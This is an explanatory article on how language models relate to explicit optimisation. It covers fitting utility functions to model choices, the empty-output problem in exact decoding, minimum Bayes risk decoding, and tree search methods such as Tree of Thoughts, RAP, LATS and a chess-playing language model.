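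Suppose a dispatcher plans every delivery round with a map and a table of points, and a new driver has studied ten thousand of those rounds but sets off without planning. On an ordinary day they may choose the same route. If the firm doubles the penalty for using fuel in the table, the dispatcher's next plan will take account of it, but the driver will carry on as before until somebody retrains them. The driver is quicker, but depends on the new round resembling the old ones.

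A fine-tuned language model uses amortised optimisation. It doesn't use the reward model to produce answers, so deleting the reward model after training would leave every answer the same. AlphaZero combines amortised optimisation, in its network, with direct optimisation, in its search.

A network could also mix the two kinds of optimisation by learning to carry out some search within its own layers or in a chain of thought. That search would be direct optimisation of a sort. We couldn't infer what it was optimising from the training reward, because training favours parameters whose outputs score well, and quite different internal procedures can produce the same outputs.

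### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Researchers can ignore the training history and test whether a finished model chooses as if it had a utility function. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers gave each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. By default, the method samples about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

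They then fitted a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone had devised for human judgements. It gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², and predicts that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. With variances of 2 each, the figure drops to 69%.

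The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred option in 92.0% of comparisons left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. Circular preferences also became rare, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as equal chances of $100 and nothing. In more capable models, the utility fitted to a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires.

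These are strong results for consistency, though the format helps, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't decline to compare two outcomes. An even split between the answers could mean indifference or a gap like the one between Thornley's egg and album. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, which is reasonable for a first test but weaker than checking the axiom.

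The larger dispute is over the claim that utility maximisation shapes what AI systems write. Critics answered that the experiments showed only that models give consistent answers to simple questions. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from what they do when something is at stake. In people, the two often differ. On the critics' view, all the choices in the experiments were stated preferences.

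A defender of the paper pointed to another test, which used open-ended questions such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The defender argued that the only way to make a language model act is to ask it what to do. The critics replied that the open-ended questions were another way of asking for the same preferences. They wanted to see one utility function fit the choices a model made in very different settings, when it had tools and its choices had actual effects.

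The defender has a point, because a model's only actions are the tokens it produces. Given the same preceding text, the model computes the word "sell" in the same way whether it goes to a reader or to a stockbroker's computer. In practice the preceding text will differ, so the defender's argument depends on whether the preferences stay the same when the setting changes. Mazeika and colleagues report a case where they changed with just the form of the question. When asked directly, models denied ranking one group's lives above another's, but their answers to many paired choices implied that they would trade lives in one group for lives in another at unequal rates.

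### Bets, lotteries and shared pots

Several later experiments gave models decisions with explicit payoffs in imaginary money. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and they picked the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

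An agent that maximises expected utility should have a cut-off, accepting contracts above some chance of success and declining those below it. The cut-off p can depend on the profit so far, w, and at the cut-off the agent is indifferent:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If the cut-off is 60% when the profit is zero, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is −1.5. Losing a dollar therefore counts one and a half times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues found that the models followed such cut-offs quite closely and that all were risk-averse.

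The models still made poor decisions because they all overestimated their chances of success. Their forecasts were worse than their utilities. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better as its failures accumulated, mostly by accepting fewer contracts, while its ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones hardly changed.

Barkan and colleagues add that every fitted utility function rises with profit, as a rational agent's should. The equation guarantees this whenever the cut-offs lie strictly between 0 and 1, because each step up in utility is then a positive multiple of the one before. Only the cut-offs test the theory, and even a close match to them can be weak evidence. A model that accepts nearly every contract will match some low cut-off nearly every time, whatever its estimates mean.

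Utility functions fit other models much less well. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) asked six small models to choose between lotteries, then fitted a wide range of economists' utility functions to the choices. For two pretrained models, the best function predicted 70% and 75% of new choices. For the versions of these models trained to follow instructions, it predicted 94% and 83%. For a reasoning model, it predicted only 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

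Six models are too few to show whether instruction training makes preferences more consistent or just makes answers to multiple-choice questions less erratic. But the spread among them supports Wang and colleagues' warning to check how well a utility function predicts a model's choices before interpreting the function's shape, because a fitting program will return a best curve even when no curve describes those choices. All six models had similar, average scores on an ordinary questionnaire about financial risk.

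A good fit can also depend on the wording of the task. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used the dictator game, in which player A divides a pot with player B and loses nothing if B refuses the offer. They fitted a utility function that subtracts a penalty for inequality from A's own share. If A offers a share p of less than half, the function is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × (1 − 2p)

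A does best to offer nothing when α is below 0.5 and to split the pot equally when α is above 0.5. Most of the models tested offered close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference, as one would expect from stable preferences.

Mistral Small 3.1's choices also varied with how the prompt framed its role. When advising player A, it recommended offering about 1% of the pot. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a participant, and about 44% when the prompt described the game from outside and asked it to play A. An adviser may have different duties from a player, so the first figure needn't conflict with the others. But the last two are offers from the same position in the same game. A utility function that covers both has to depend on how the prompt is worded, which brings it closer to the trick of giving a score of 1 to whatever the system does.

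Some of the apparent generosity may also come from the models' training data. When asked to explain an offer of 40%, Microsoft's Phi 4 cited game theory research in which offers of 40% to 50% are commonly accepted. But in the dictator game, A's payoff doesn't depend on whether B accepts. Cook and colleagues suggest that the models recognise famous experiments and reproduce what they learned about them in training. In a longer task, where a model had to accept or reject a series of job offers, its choices were harder to fit to any stable preference.

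### Do stated probabilities guide the choices?

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities as well as utilities, and a language model can be prompted for probability estimates. A second paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), used such estimates to infer how models weigh different mistakes. The researchers gave four models descriptions of patients and asked separately for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From these they estimated the relative disutility the models assigned to a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral.

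Suppose a missed case has a loss of 4, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5. For a patient with a 30% chance of the disease, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. With these losses, it should defer for any probability between 12.5% and 50%.

The fitted costs matched between 61% and 82% of the models' decisions, while the costs the models reported matched between 24% and 60%. So a model's account of its own priorities was a poor guide to what it did. Some decisions were easy to match, though, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time.

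These estimates assume that the probability a model states is its real belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests that assumption on the same four medical tasks and the same models. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has gathered about a patient, its decision should add no information about who is ill. But if, among patients given a 30% chance, those the model diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those it doesn't, the decision contains information that the 30% left out. Yamin and colleagues found extra information in the decisions for all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was often small. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5.

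They also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6, the evidence was compatible with no movement at some steps, and in one the choices moved the wrong way. Passing both tests would show only that the choices could have come from a near-rational agent with those beliefs. A model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also pass.

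The problem is even harder when the probabilities aren't stated. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) uses a single number to measure how closely an agent follows expected utility. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as the number grows it picks the option with the highest expected utility more reliably. In simulations, a realistic number of choices could be enough to estimate this measure precisely while leaving the agent's beliefs and utilities almost undetermined. As with the courier's bridge, the choice alone doesn't show whether a belief or a utility led to it.

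Helzner tried the measure on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both older models by then, using insurance claims and bets on coloured balls. For GPT-4o, the measure fell as the sampling temperature rose, from about 110 to 52 on the bets. How closely GPT-4o followed expected utility therefore changed even though its parameters did not. The data for Claude showed no clear trend, but the insurance data could have revealed only a very large one.

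### What a good fit reveals about mechanism

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that a model calculates utilities. The ideal policy from KL-penalised training has exactly the form that many of these tests check for, with each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of a number, but it doesn't use the reward when it runs. A researcher who fitted utilities to the example at β = 1 would get r + ln π₀, which is about −0.36 for A, −0.61 for B and −0.30 for C. These utilities predict the choices perfectly, and they put A above B because they mix the reward with how common each answer was before fine-tuning.

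Showing how a model makes its choices requires evidence from inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the fitted utility of each outcome. In the smallest model the probes did little better than chance, while in a model with 70 billion parameters they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. The larger network therefore contains information about how it will rank an outcome, but that doesn't establish that the information causes the choice, since a probe can also detect something that is only correlated with it. To find out, researchers would have to change the internal quantity and see whether the choices change. In a similar experiment, Cook and colleagues shifted the offers towards self-interest by adding *control vectors* to the networks' internal activity, but those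 vectors represented behavioural concepts, and nobody had shown that they represented a utility.

One can also test from outside the model whether its beliefs and utilities behave as separate parts. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues gave models the correct probability for each patient. If this had changed only the models' forecasts, one could have predicted the improvement in their decisions by combining the new probabilities with the utilities fitted to their earlier decisions. However, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26. Refitting the utilities to the new decisions raised it to 0.75, but that is a lenient test because it uses the same decisions whose results it predicts. With a probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis, so the new forecast had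 also changed their apparent utilities.

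## What happens when a search program maximises a language model's own probabilities?

A language model assigns every possible answer a probability that it would write that answer. The simplest way to apply classical search is to use this probability as the score and look for the highest-scoring text. Machine translation researchers did this for years, and it worked well as long as the search was imperfect. But when a program found the most probable translation, it was often empty.

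### Greedy, beam and exact search

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Programs usually add logarithms instead, because the product soon becomes too small to store accurately. For a prompt x and an answer y,

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁), summed over all tokens j

The last token of every answer is a special one that marks its end.

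*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step. Suppose an answer can begin with "It" (60%) or "Your" (40%). The most probable continuation has a probability of 30% after "It" and 90% after "Your". Greedy decoding starts with "It" and produces a text with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. It misses the text starting with "Your", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

*Beam search* keeps several beginnings at once. With a beam width of n, the program extends each of its n beginnings by every possible token and keeps the n most probable results. A width of 2 is enough to find the better text in this example. But beam search can still drop a beginning that would have led to the most probable text. Stahlberg (2019) notes in *Neural Machine Translation* that it can even return a less probable text than greedy decoding.

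No program can check every possible text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Exact search* is still sometimes possible, since a text's probability can only fall as the text gets longer. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a program that first used beam search to find one complete translation. If that translation had a probability of 0.01, the program could abandon any partial translation whose probability fell below 0.01, because adding tokens could not raise it. Whenever the program found a more probable complete translation, it raised the threshold. The PYRRHUS planner discarded partial delivery plans by the same reasoning. Stahlberg and Byrne's program was too slow for everyday translation, but it was certain to find the most probable text.

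### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English news sentences into German with a standard translation model of the time. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
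| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the model gave its highest probability to an empty translation, consisting of the end marker alone. Beam search produced usable translations only because it failed to find these empty ones. With the beam widened to 100, the search was ten times slower and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences, and the BLEU score fell because the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors". A larger, highly tuned model still gave an empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

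In chess or route planning, more search generally helps because the score measures or approximates what the user wants. Here more search made the output worse, so the model's probabilities were a poor measure of what the user wants.

### Why probability is a poor utility function

One reason is a bias towards short texts. Suppose a model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 80%. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1.2%, so an empty translation is more probable if the model gives a 2% chance to stopping immediately. A good 40-token translation has a probability of only about 0.013%, so even a 0.1% chance of stopping immediately makes the empty translation more probable. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

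Banning the empty translation didn't solve the problem. When translations had to be more than a quarter as long as the original, exact search still returned many that were only 30% to 50% as long. But when translations had to match the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. So probability was a decent guide to quality among translations of the right length. A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the length. Exact search scored 36.4 with this change, still slightly below ordinary beam search.

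Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model can have a useless most probable output. ("MAP", short for maximum a posteriori, means choosing the most probable text.) Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, but a small share of the training examples have one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the most probable output once the share of bad examples exceeds about 8 in 10^30. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model must give its highest probability to a bad text, although sampling from it would produce a bad text only once in a trillion tries.

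The same thing can happen without bad data. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a 2024 survey, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it almost never occurs, because vastly more sequences have about 51 heads. Similarly, if a good answer can be phrased in a million ways, its probability is divided among a million texts, and each of them can be less probable than an empty response.

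Sampling, by contrast, can reproduce errors from the training data. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story would have about ten mistakes, but the most probable story would have none. Lowering the temperature is a compromise between sampling and search, since it favours probable tokens without searching for the most probable text.

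### Do newer models have the same fault?

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on three language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts. For LLaMA, a pretrained model that Meta released in 2023, the most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions. Training on complete answers therefore greatly reduced the problem, but Guanaco's most probable answer was often a piece of the prompt. The prompts for which LLaMA's most probable answer wasn't empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer, as one would expect if the problem arises when an answer can be phrased well in many ways.

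These models are old now, and exact search needs probabilities that aren't available for many newer models. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, point out that such models are often available only through interfaces that return text. The more recent evidence comes from beam search, which is a much weaker test. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, found that beam search with a width of 10 did slightly worse than greedy decoding on average across five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on trivia questions with one answer and found that the two methods performed almost equally well. Searching harder for probable text therefore helped little or not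 at all in these tests, but they don't establish how often a current model's most probable answer is empty.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* does maximise an explicit expected utility. "Risk" here means expected loss, and minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility. Shankar Kumar and Byrne proposed the method for an older kind of translation program in the early 2000s. It samples n answers from the model, compares each with all the others using a utility function u, and keeps the answer with the highest average:

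choose the y with the highest (1/n) × Σ u(y, yⱼ), summed over all samples yⱼ

The utility u(y, yⱼ) measures how good answer y would be if yⱼ were the ideal answer. Since nobody knows the ideal answer, the samples stand in for it, and the expected utility formula uses the model's probabilities as the forecast of which answer is ideal.

Suppose someone asks when a parcel came, and the model gives three answers: A, "It arrived on Monday", with a probability of 0.40; B, "It arrived on Tuesday", with 0.35; and C, "It came on Tuesday", with 0.25. The utility of an answer compared with itself is 1. B and C mean the same thing in slightly different words, so u(B, C) = 0.9, while u(A, B) and u(A, C) are 0.1. The expected utilities are:

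EU(A) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.46

EU(B) = 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.615

EU(C) = 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.605

This rule selects B, even though A is the most probable single text, because B resembles C. An empty answer would score badly because it resembles almost nothing else the model writes.

*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing the most probable text is a special case of the same rule. The utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Each answer's expected utility is then its probability, so the rule chooses A, at 0.40. This is a strange utility function for language, because a translation that differs from the ideal one by a comma gets the same score as a blank page.

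Majority voting is another special case. For a sum or a multiple-choice question, a program can extract the final answer from each sample and set u to 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't. Tomov and colleagues prove that the best choice is then the most common final answer. In the parcel example, if only the day counts, Tuesday wins by 60% to 40%. Developers call this method *self-consistency* and use it to combine chains of thought that reach their answers by different routes.

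A vote gives the right answer only if that answer is already the most common one among the samples, so voting is unlikely to help when the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. With 20 samples per question from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, voting was wrong on 41.6% of the trivia questions, compared with 42.4% for a single sample and 41.8% for greedy decoding.

### Results on open-ended requests

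Agreement between two answers is harder to measure for open-ended requests. Wu and colleagues used Prometheus, a language model trained to grade answers. Prometheus scored each answer from 1 to 5, using another sample as the reference, and this score served as the utility. They drew 30 samples per request from each of the five Llama models. The table gives the average change compared with greedy decoding on two sets of requests, both graded by GPT-4o. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an answer beats one from GPT-4, and MT-Bench gives marks out of 10.

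| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, percentage points | MT-Bench, marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Best-of-30, Prometheus without a reference | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR, word overlap as the utility | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR, Prometheus as the utility | +3.62 | +0.28 |

The gains were modest, but all five models improved on both tests. Even comparing samples by counting shared words helped a little. Wu and colleagues suggest that MBR beat best-of-n with the same judge because judges grade more accurately when they have a reference answer, and because averaging over 30 references smooths out individual mistakes. The gains were larger for writing than for mathematics and code, perhaps because few of the samples for a hard problem are correct.

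The judge has to compare every pair of samples, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Thirty samples need about 900 comparisons. Ichihara and colleagues proved that, for certain utility functions, the error due to sampling shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples and, if the program compares all pairs, 16 times as many comparisons. Wu and colleagues varied the number of samples for only one model, and the benefit levelled off at around 20.

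They also avoided this extra computation on each request by using the samples MBR ranked best and worst as training pairs for direct preference optimisation. After three rounds, a 13-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding won 15.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 8.2% with greedy decoding and 13.6% with MBR before this training. A smaller model recovered most of the benefit on that test. This is amortised optimisation again, with the explicit utility used only in training.

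### When the average answer is the wrong one

A utility based on similarity favours answers in the middle of the range, which can be a mistake when there are several good kinds of answer. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps failing. The prompt tells the model to choose between giving repair steps and writing an email requesting a replacement. Standard minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picked an answer that mixed the two, because that answer resembled samples of both kinds.

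To measure how often this happens, they built 3,000 sets of answers that mixed different kinds, such as lists and paragraphs. They then checked whether the answer MBR chose was the best of its kind. With two common similarity measures, this was true in only 36.3% and 48.3% of cases.

One proposed remedy ignores any comparison in which the two answers are too different. On single-turn MT-Bench requests, this raised a 13-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%. But MT-Bench has only 80 such requests, so the difference is 11 answers. The same remedy slightly lowered the results on AlpacaEval and on longer conversations. It also seems unlikely that a model of this size beats GPT-4o nine times out of ten. The judge was Prometheus, and its biases may account for part of the score.

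The direction of the comparison can matter too. In the parcel example, u(B, C) equals u(C, B), but some measures give a different score when the two texts are swapped. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) varied the weight of the reverse comparison in translation tests on an older model. More weight made results worse with BLEU as the utility and generally better with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words. A developer would therefore have to tune the weight for each utility function.

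Standard MBR also can't choose an answer outside its samples. Tomov and colleagues partly remove this limit for answers with a simple structure. Suppose the question is which oceans border the United States, and three samples list the Pacific and Atlantic, the Pacific and Arctic, and the Atlantic and Arctic. If each wrongly included or omitted ocean counts as one error, the best answer contains every ocean that appears in at least half of the samples. That gives the correct answer, all three oceans, even though no sample includes them all. The method also avoids comparing every pair of samples. On questions with several answers, it cut the average number of such errors for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 0.71 with greedy decoding to 0.60, while picking the best existing sample gave 0.67. The gains were largest when the samples disagreed most. If three samples each list a different ocean,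 the method returns an empty list, which Tomov and colleagues treat as a sensible way to abstain.

### Agreement and consequences

All these utility functions compare texts with other texts, so an answer with a mistake that most of the samples share will score highest. Ichihara and colleagues' bound on the error has a second part, which depends on how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human one, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce it. Daheim and colleagues address this by pooling samples from several models. They found that pooling helped more when the models' predictions were more varied, presumably because a mistake that the models share will still score higher than the right answer.

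Similarity also doesn't account for what happens when someone acts on the answer. Suppose a model is asked whether the courier's bridge is open, and the answer is "open" in 70% of its samples. The majority vote is then "open", whatever the van is carrying. But with the courier's original utilities, the ring road is the better choice whenever the chance that the bridge is open is below about 73%. The MBR formula would also select the ring road if u scored each choice of road by its consequences. A developer would have to supply those scores, and would need good reason to treat the share of samples as a forecast about the bridge.

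## How has tree search been added to language models, and what has it gained?

Beam search ranks texts by their probability, and minimum Bayes risk decoding ranks them by their similarity to other texts. In 2023 several research groups built searches that instead rank unfinished solutions by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer. A branch in these searches is usually a whole reasoning step or an action, not a single token. The language model proposes the steps and often predicts or scores their results, while an ordinary program stores the tree and decides which branch to extend.

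### The Game of 24

An early test of tree search was the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. A model that starts with 4 + 9 = 13 can no longer succeed, because no combination of the remaining numbers, 13, 10 and 13, makes 24.

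In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 consider several first steps. Their program asked the model for possible next steps, then asked it three times to rate whether the numbers left after each step could make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The model could judge this by trying a few sums or noticing that the numbers were too small. The program kept the five best-rated states, asked for next steps from each, and stopped after three steps. The ratings work as a value function that needed no training.

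The results are for 100 fairly hard games:

| Method, with GPT-4 | Games solved |
| --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote of 100 chains | 9.0% |
| 100 chains, counted as solved if any is right | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 state per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 states per step | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had failed by the end of their first step, which explains why comparing first steps helped. Good proposals mattered more than good ratings. When GPT-3.5 both proposed and rated the steps, the search solved 19% of games. Using GPT-4 only for the ratings raised this to 31%, while using it only for the proposals raised it to 64%.

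A conventional program can solve this game without a language model. There are at most 36 options for the first step, 18 for the second and 6 for the third, which makes 3,888 sequences, and the program can try them all in a fraction of a second. The experiment is still evidence that search can make up for a language model's bad first guesses.

On small crosswords, Tree of Thoughts filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 15.6% for a chain of thought. But it sometimes abandoned correct branches because GPT-4 rated them wrongly. For example, GPT-4 took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues stopped the program from abandoning branches, it reached the solutions to three puzzles that it had missed before, but it did worse overall.

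### Predicted results and real ones

In the Game of 24, simple arithmetic gives the numbers left after each step. In other problems, predicting the next state is harder. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) makes this prediction a separate task for the model. Its method, RAP (reasoning via planning), uses one prompt to have a language model propose actions and another to have the same model describe the state that follows. It then runs MCTS over these descriptions.

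Blocksworld is an old planning puzzle in which an agent rearranges blocks into given stacks. Using RAP with 20 rounds of search, a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters solved every puzzle that needed two moves, 88% of those that needed four and 42% of those that needed six. With a chain of thought instead, the same model solved 17%, 2% and none. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 50%, 63% and 40% with a chain of thought. Search therefore let the weaker model do much better than GPT-4 on the two- and four-move puzzles and about as well on the six-move ones.

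Some of this gain came from classical planning. Hao and colleagues generated the legal moves from the puzzle's rules and scored each state partly by how many of the goal's conditions it met. In a later test on a larger set of puzzles, using a 70-billion-parameter model, RAP solved 51% of the puzzles, compared with 5% for chain of thought. RAP solved only 9% of the puzzles that needed twelve moves.

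School mathematics has no such count, so RAP relied on the model for the whole score. An action there is a sub-question, and its score is

r = r₁^α × r₂^(1−α)

Here r₁ is the model's own rating of how useful the sub-question is, and r₂ is the share of its sampled answers that agree with each other. With α = 0.5, a sub-question rated 0.9 for usefulness scores 0.6 if only 40% of its answers agree. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the same model serves as policy, world model and reward model. If the model has learned something false, the error can therefore distort the steps it proposes, the outcomes it predicts and the scores it gives, and more search won't reveal it.

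*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the predictions with real results wherever possible. Its system, LATS, carries out each action, such as running code or clicking on a web page, and adds the result to the tree. The model then scores the new state, and the program combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the program adds it to the prompt for later attempts. The method works only where the program can return to an earlier state.

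Zhou and colleagues tested three tree-search methods on the Game of 24 with GPT-3.5. Tree of Thoughts solved 20% of games, RAP 40% and LATS 44%, compared with 8% for chain-of-thought prompting. LATS had a larger lead on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, where it could run each program on tests that the model had written. It solved 83.8% of the tasks, compared with 63.1% for RAP and 46.9% for chain-of-thought prompting.

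The tree added much less with GPT-4. LATS solved 92.7% of the programming tasks, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. But Reflexion, a simpler method that uses feedback to revise one attempt at a time, solved 91.0%, so most of the improvement was available without a tree.

Tree search has a clearer advantage on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The best of 250 separate attempts was right for 42% of questions, while LATS, which built a tree from 50 attempts with five branches at each step, was right for 63%. When the model didn't score the states in the tree, LATS was right for only 37%. In all these runs, the system received feedback from the test software on whether its answer was right, which a user with a real question can't provide.

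### A language model that plays chess

These systems all rely on a general model to perform its roles in the search well enough. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, instead trained a model specifically to be the world model, value function and policy of a search. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, used the company's Gemini architecture with 2.7 billion parameters and trained the model from scratch only on text records of chess, chess with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex.

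A training example might contain a chess position and a move. The model had to write the position after the move, list legal moves with a value for each, and name the best one. The chess values came from Stockfish, which measures a player's advantage c in hundredths of a pawn. A formula turned this into a percentage chance of winning:

W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A one-pawn advantage gives 59%, and a three-pawn advantage gives 75%. For each move, the model assigns a probability to each of 64 ranges of W. Without search, it can play the move with the highest average W.

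The average works better than the most probable range. In a nearly equal position, a draw may be the most likely result of many moves, but some offer better winning chances than others. Using the average raised the model's Elo rating from 2875 to 2923. On Elo, the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, with a draw counting as half.

In *external search*, as Schultz and colleagues call it, a separate program runs MCTS and queries the model whenever it reaches a new position. The model writes the position that results from the move, the legal replies and their values, so no chess program has to supply the rules during the game. The search program takes the highest value as the value of the position and uses the individual values to decide which moves to explore first.

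| Player | Estimated chess Elo |
| --- | --- |
| Model without search | 2923 |
| With 100 simulations per move | 2988 |
| With 250 | 3088 |
| With 500 | 3131 |
| With 1,000 | 3157 |
| With 2,000 | 3209 |
| Stockfish, strongest setting tested | 3474 |

Searching with 2,000 simulations raises the model's rating by 286 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the model without search. Schultz and colleagues estimated the ratings from games against Stockfish at various strengths, using Stockfish's published ratings for blitz, a fast form of chess. They warn that the estimates for the searching players are not accurate, because those players are too slow for blitz. The steady improvement with more simulations is therefore better evidence that search helps than any single rating.

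Search also helped in the other games. In Connect Four, 1,000 simulations raised the model's rating from 98 to 499, on a scale that compares only the players in the experiment. In Hex, 500 simulations raised it from 713 to 1,048, but a conventional program had to supply the rules because the model hadn't learned to track the board well enough.

The learned world model was very reliable in chess. Its top move was legal in 99.9% of positions from chess puzzles, and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions unlike any in normal play. If the model's output breaks the required format, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it. This check can't catch an incorrect position that is properly formatted, so the search still depends on the model's accuracy. Memorization alone can't explain that accuracy, since only about 10% of the positions in the test games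 appeared in the training data, and virtually none of those between moves 20 and 50.

Schultz and colleagues also trained a version that writes out the search tree itself, a method they call *internal search*. They turned search trees into text and trained the model further on a mixture of these and the original examples. The prompt sets how many moves deep the tree goes and how many moves the model considers at each position. The model lists its best moves, writes the position after each one, does the same for the replies, carries the results back to the start, and names its choice. It does all this in one continuous piece of text, without an outside program.

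In one example, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out the replies to its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The trees had the requested shape in 99.6% of about 6,000 positions, and bigger trees made the model play better. For these tests, Schultz and colleagues ended each game once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in positions it was winning.

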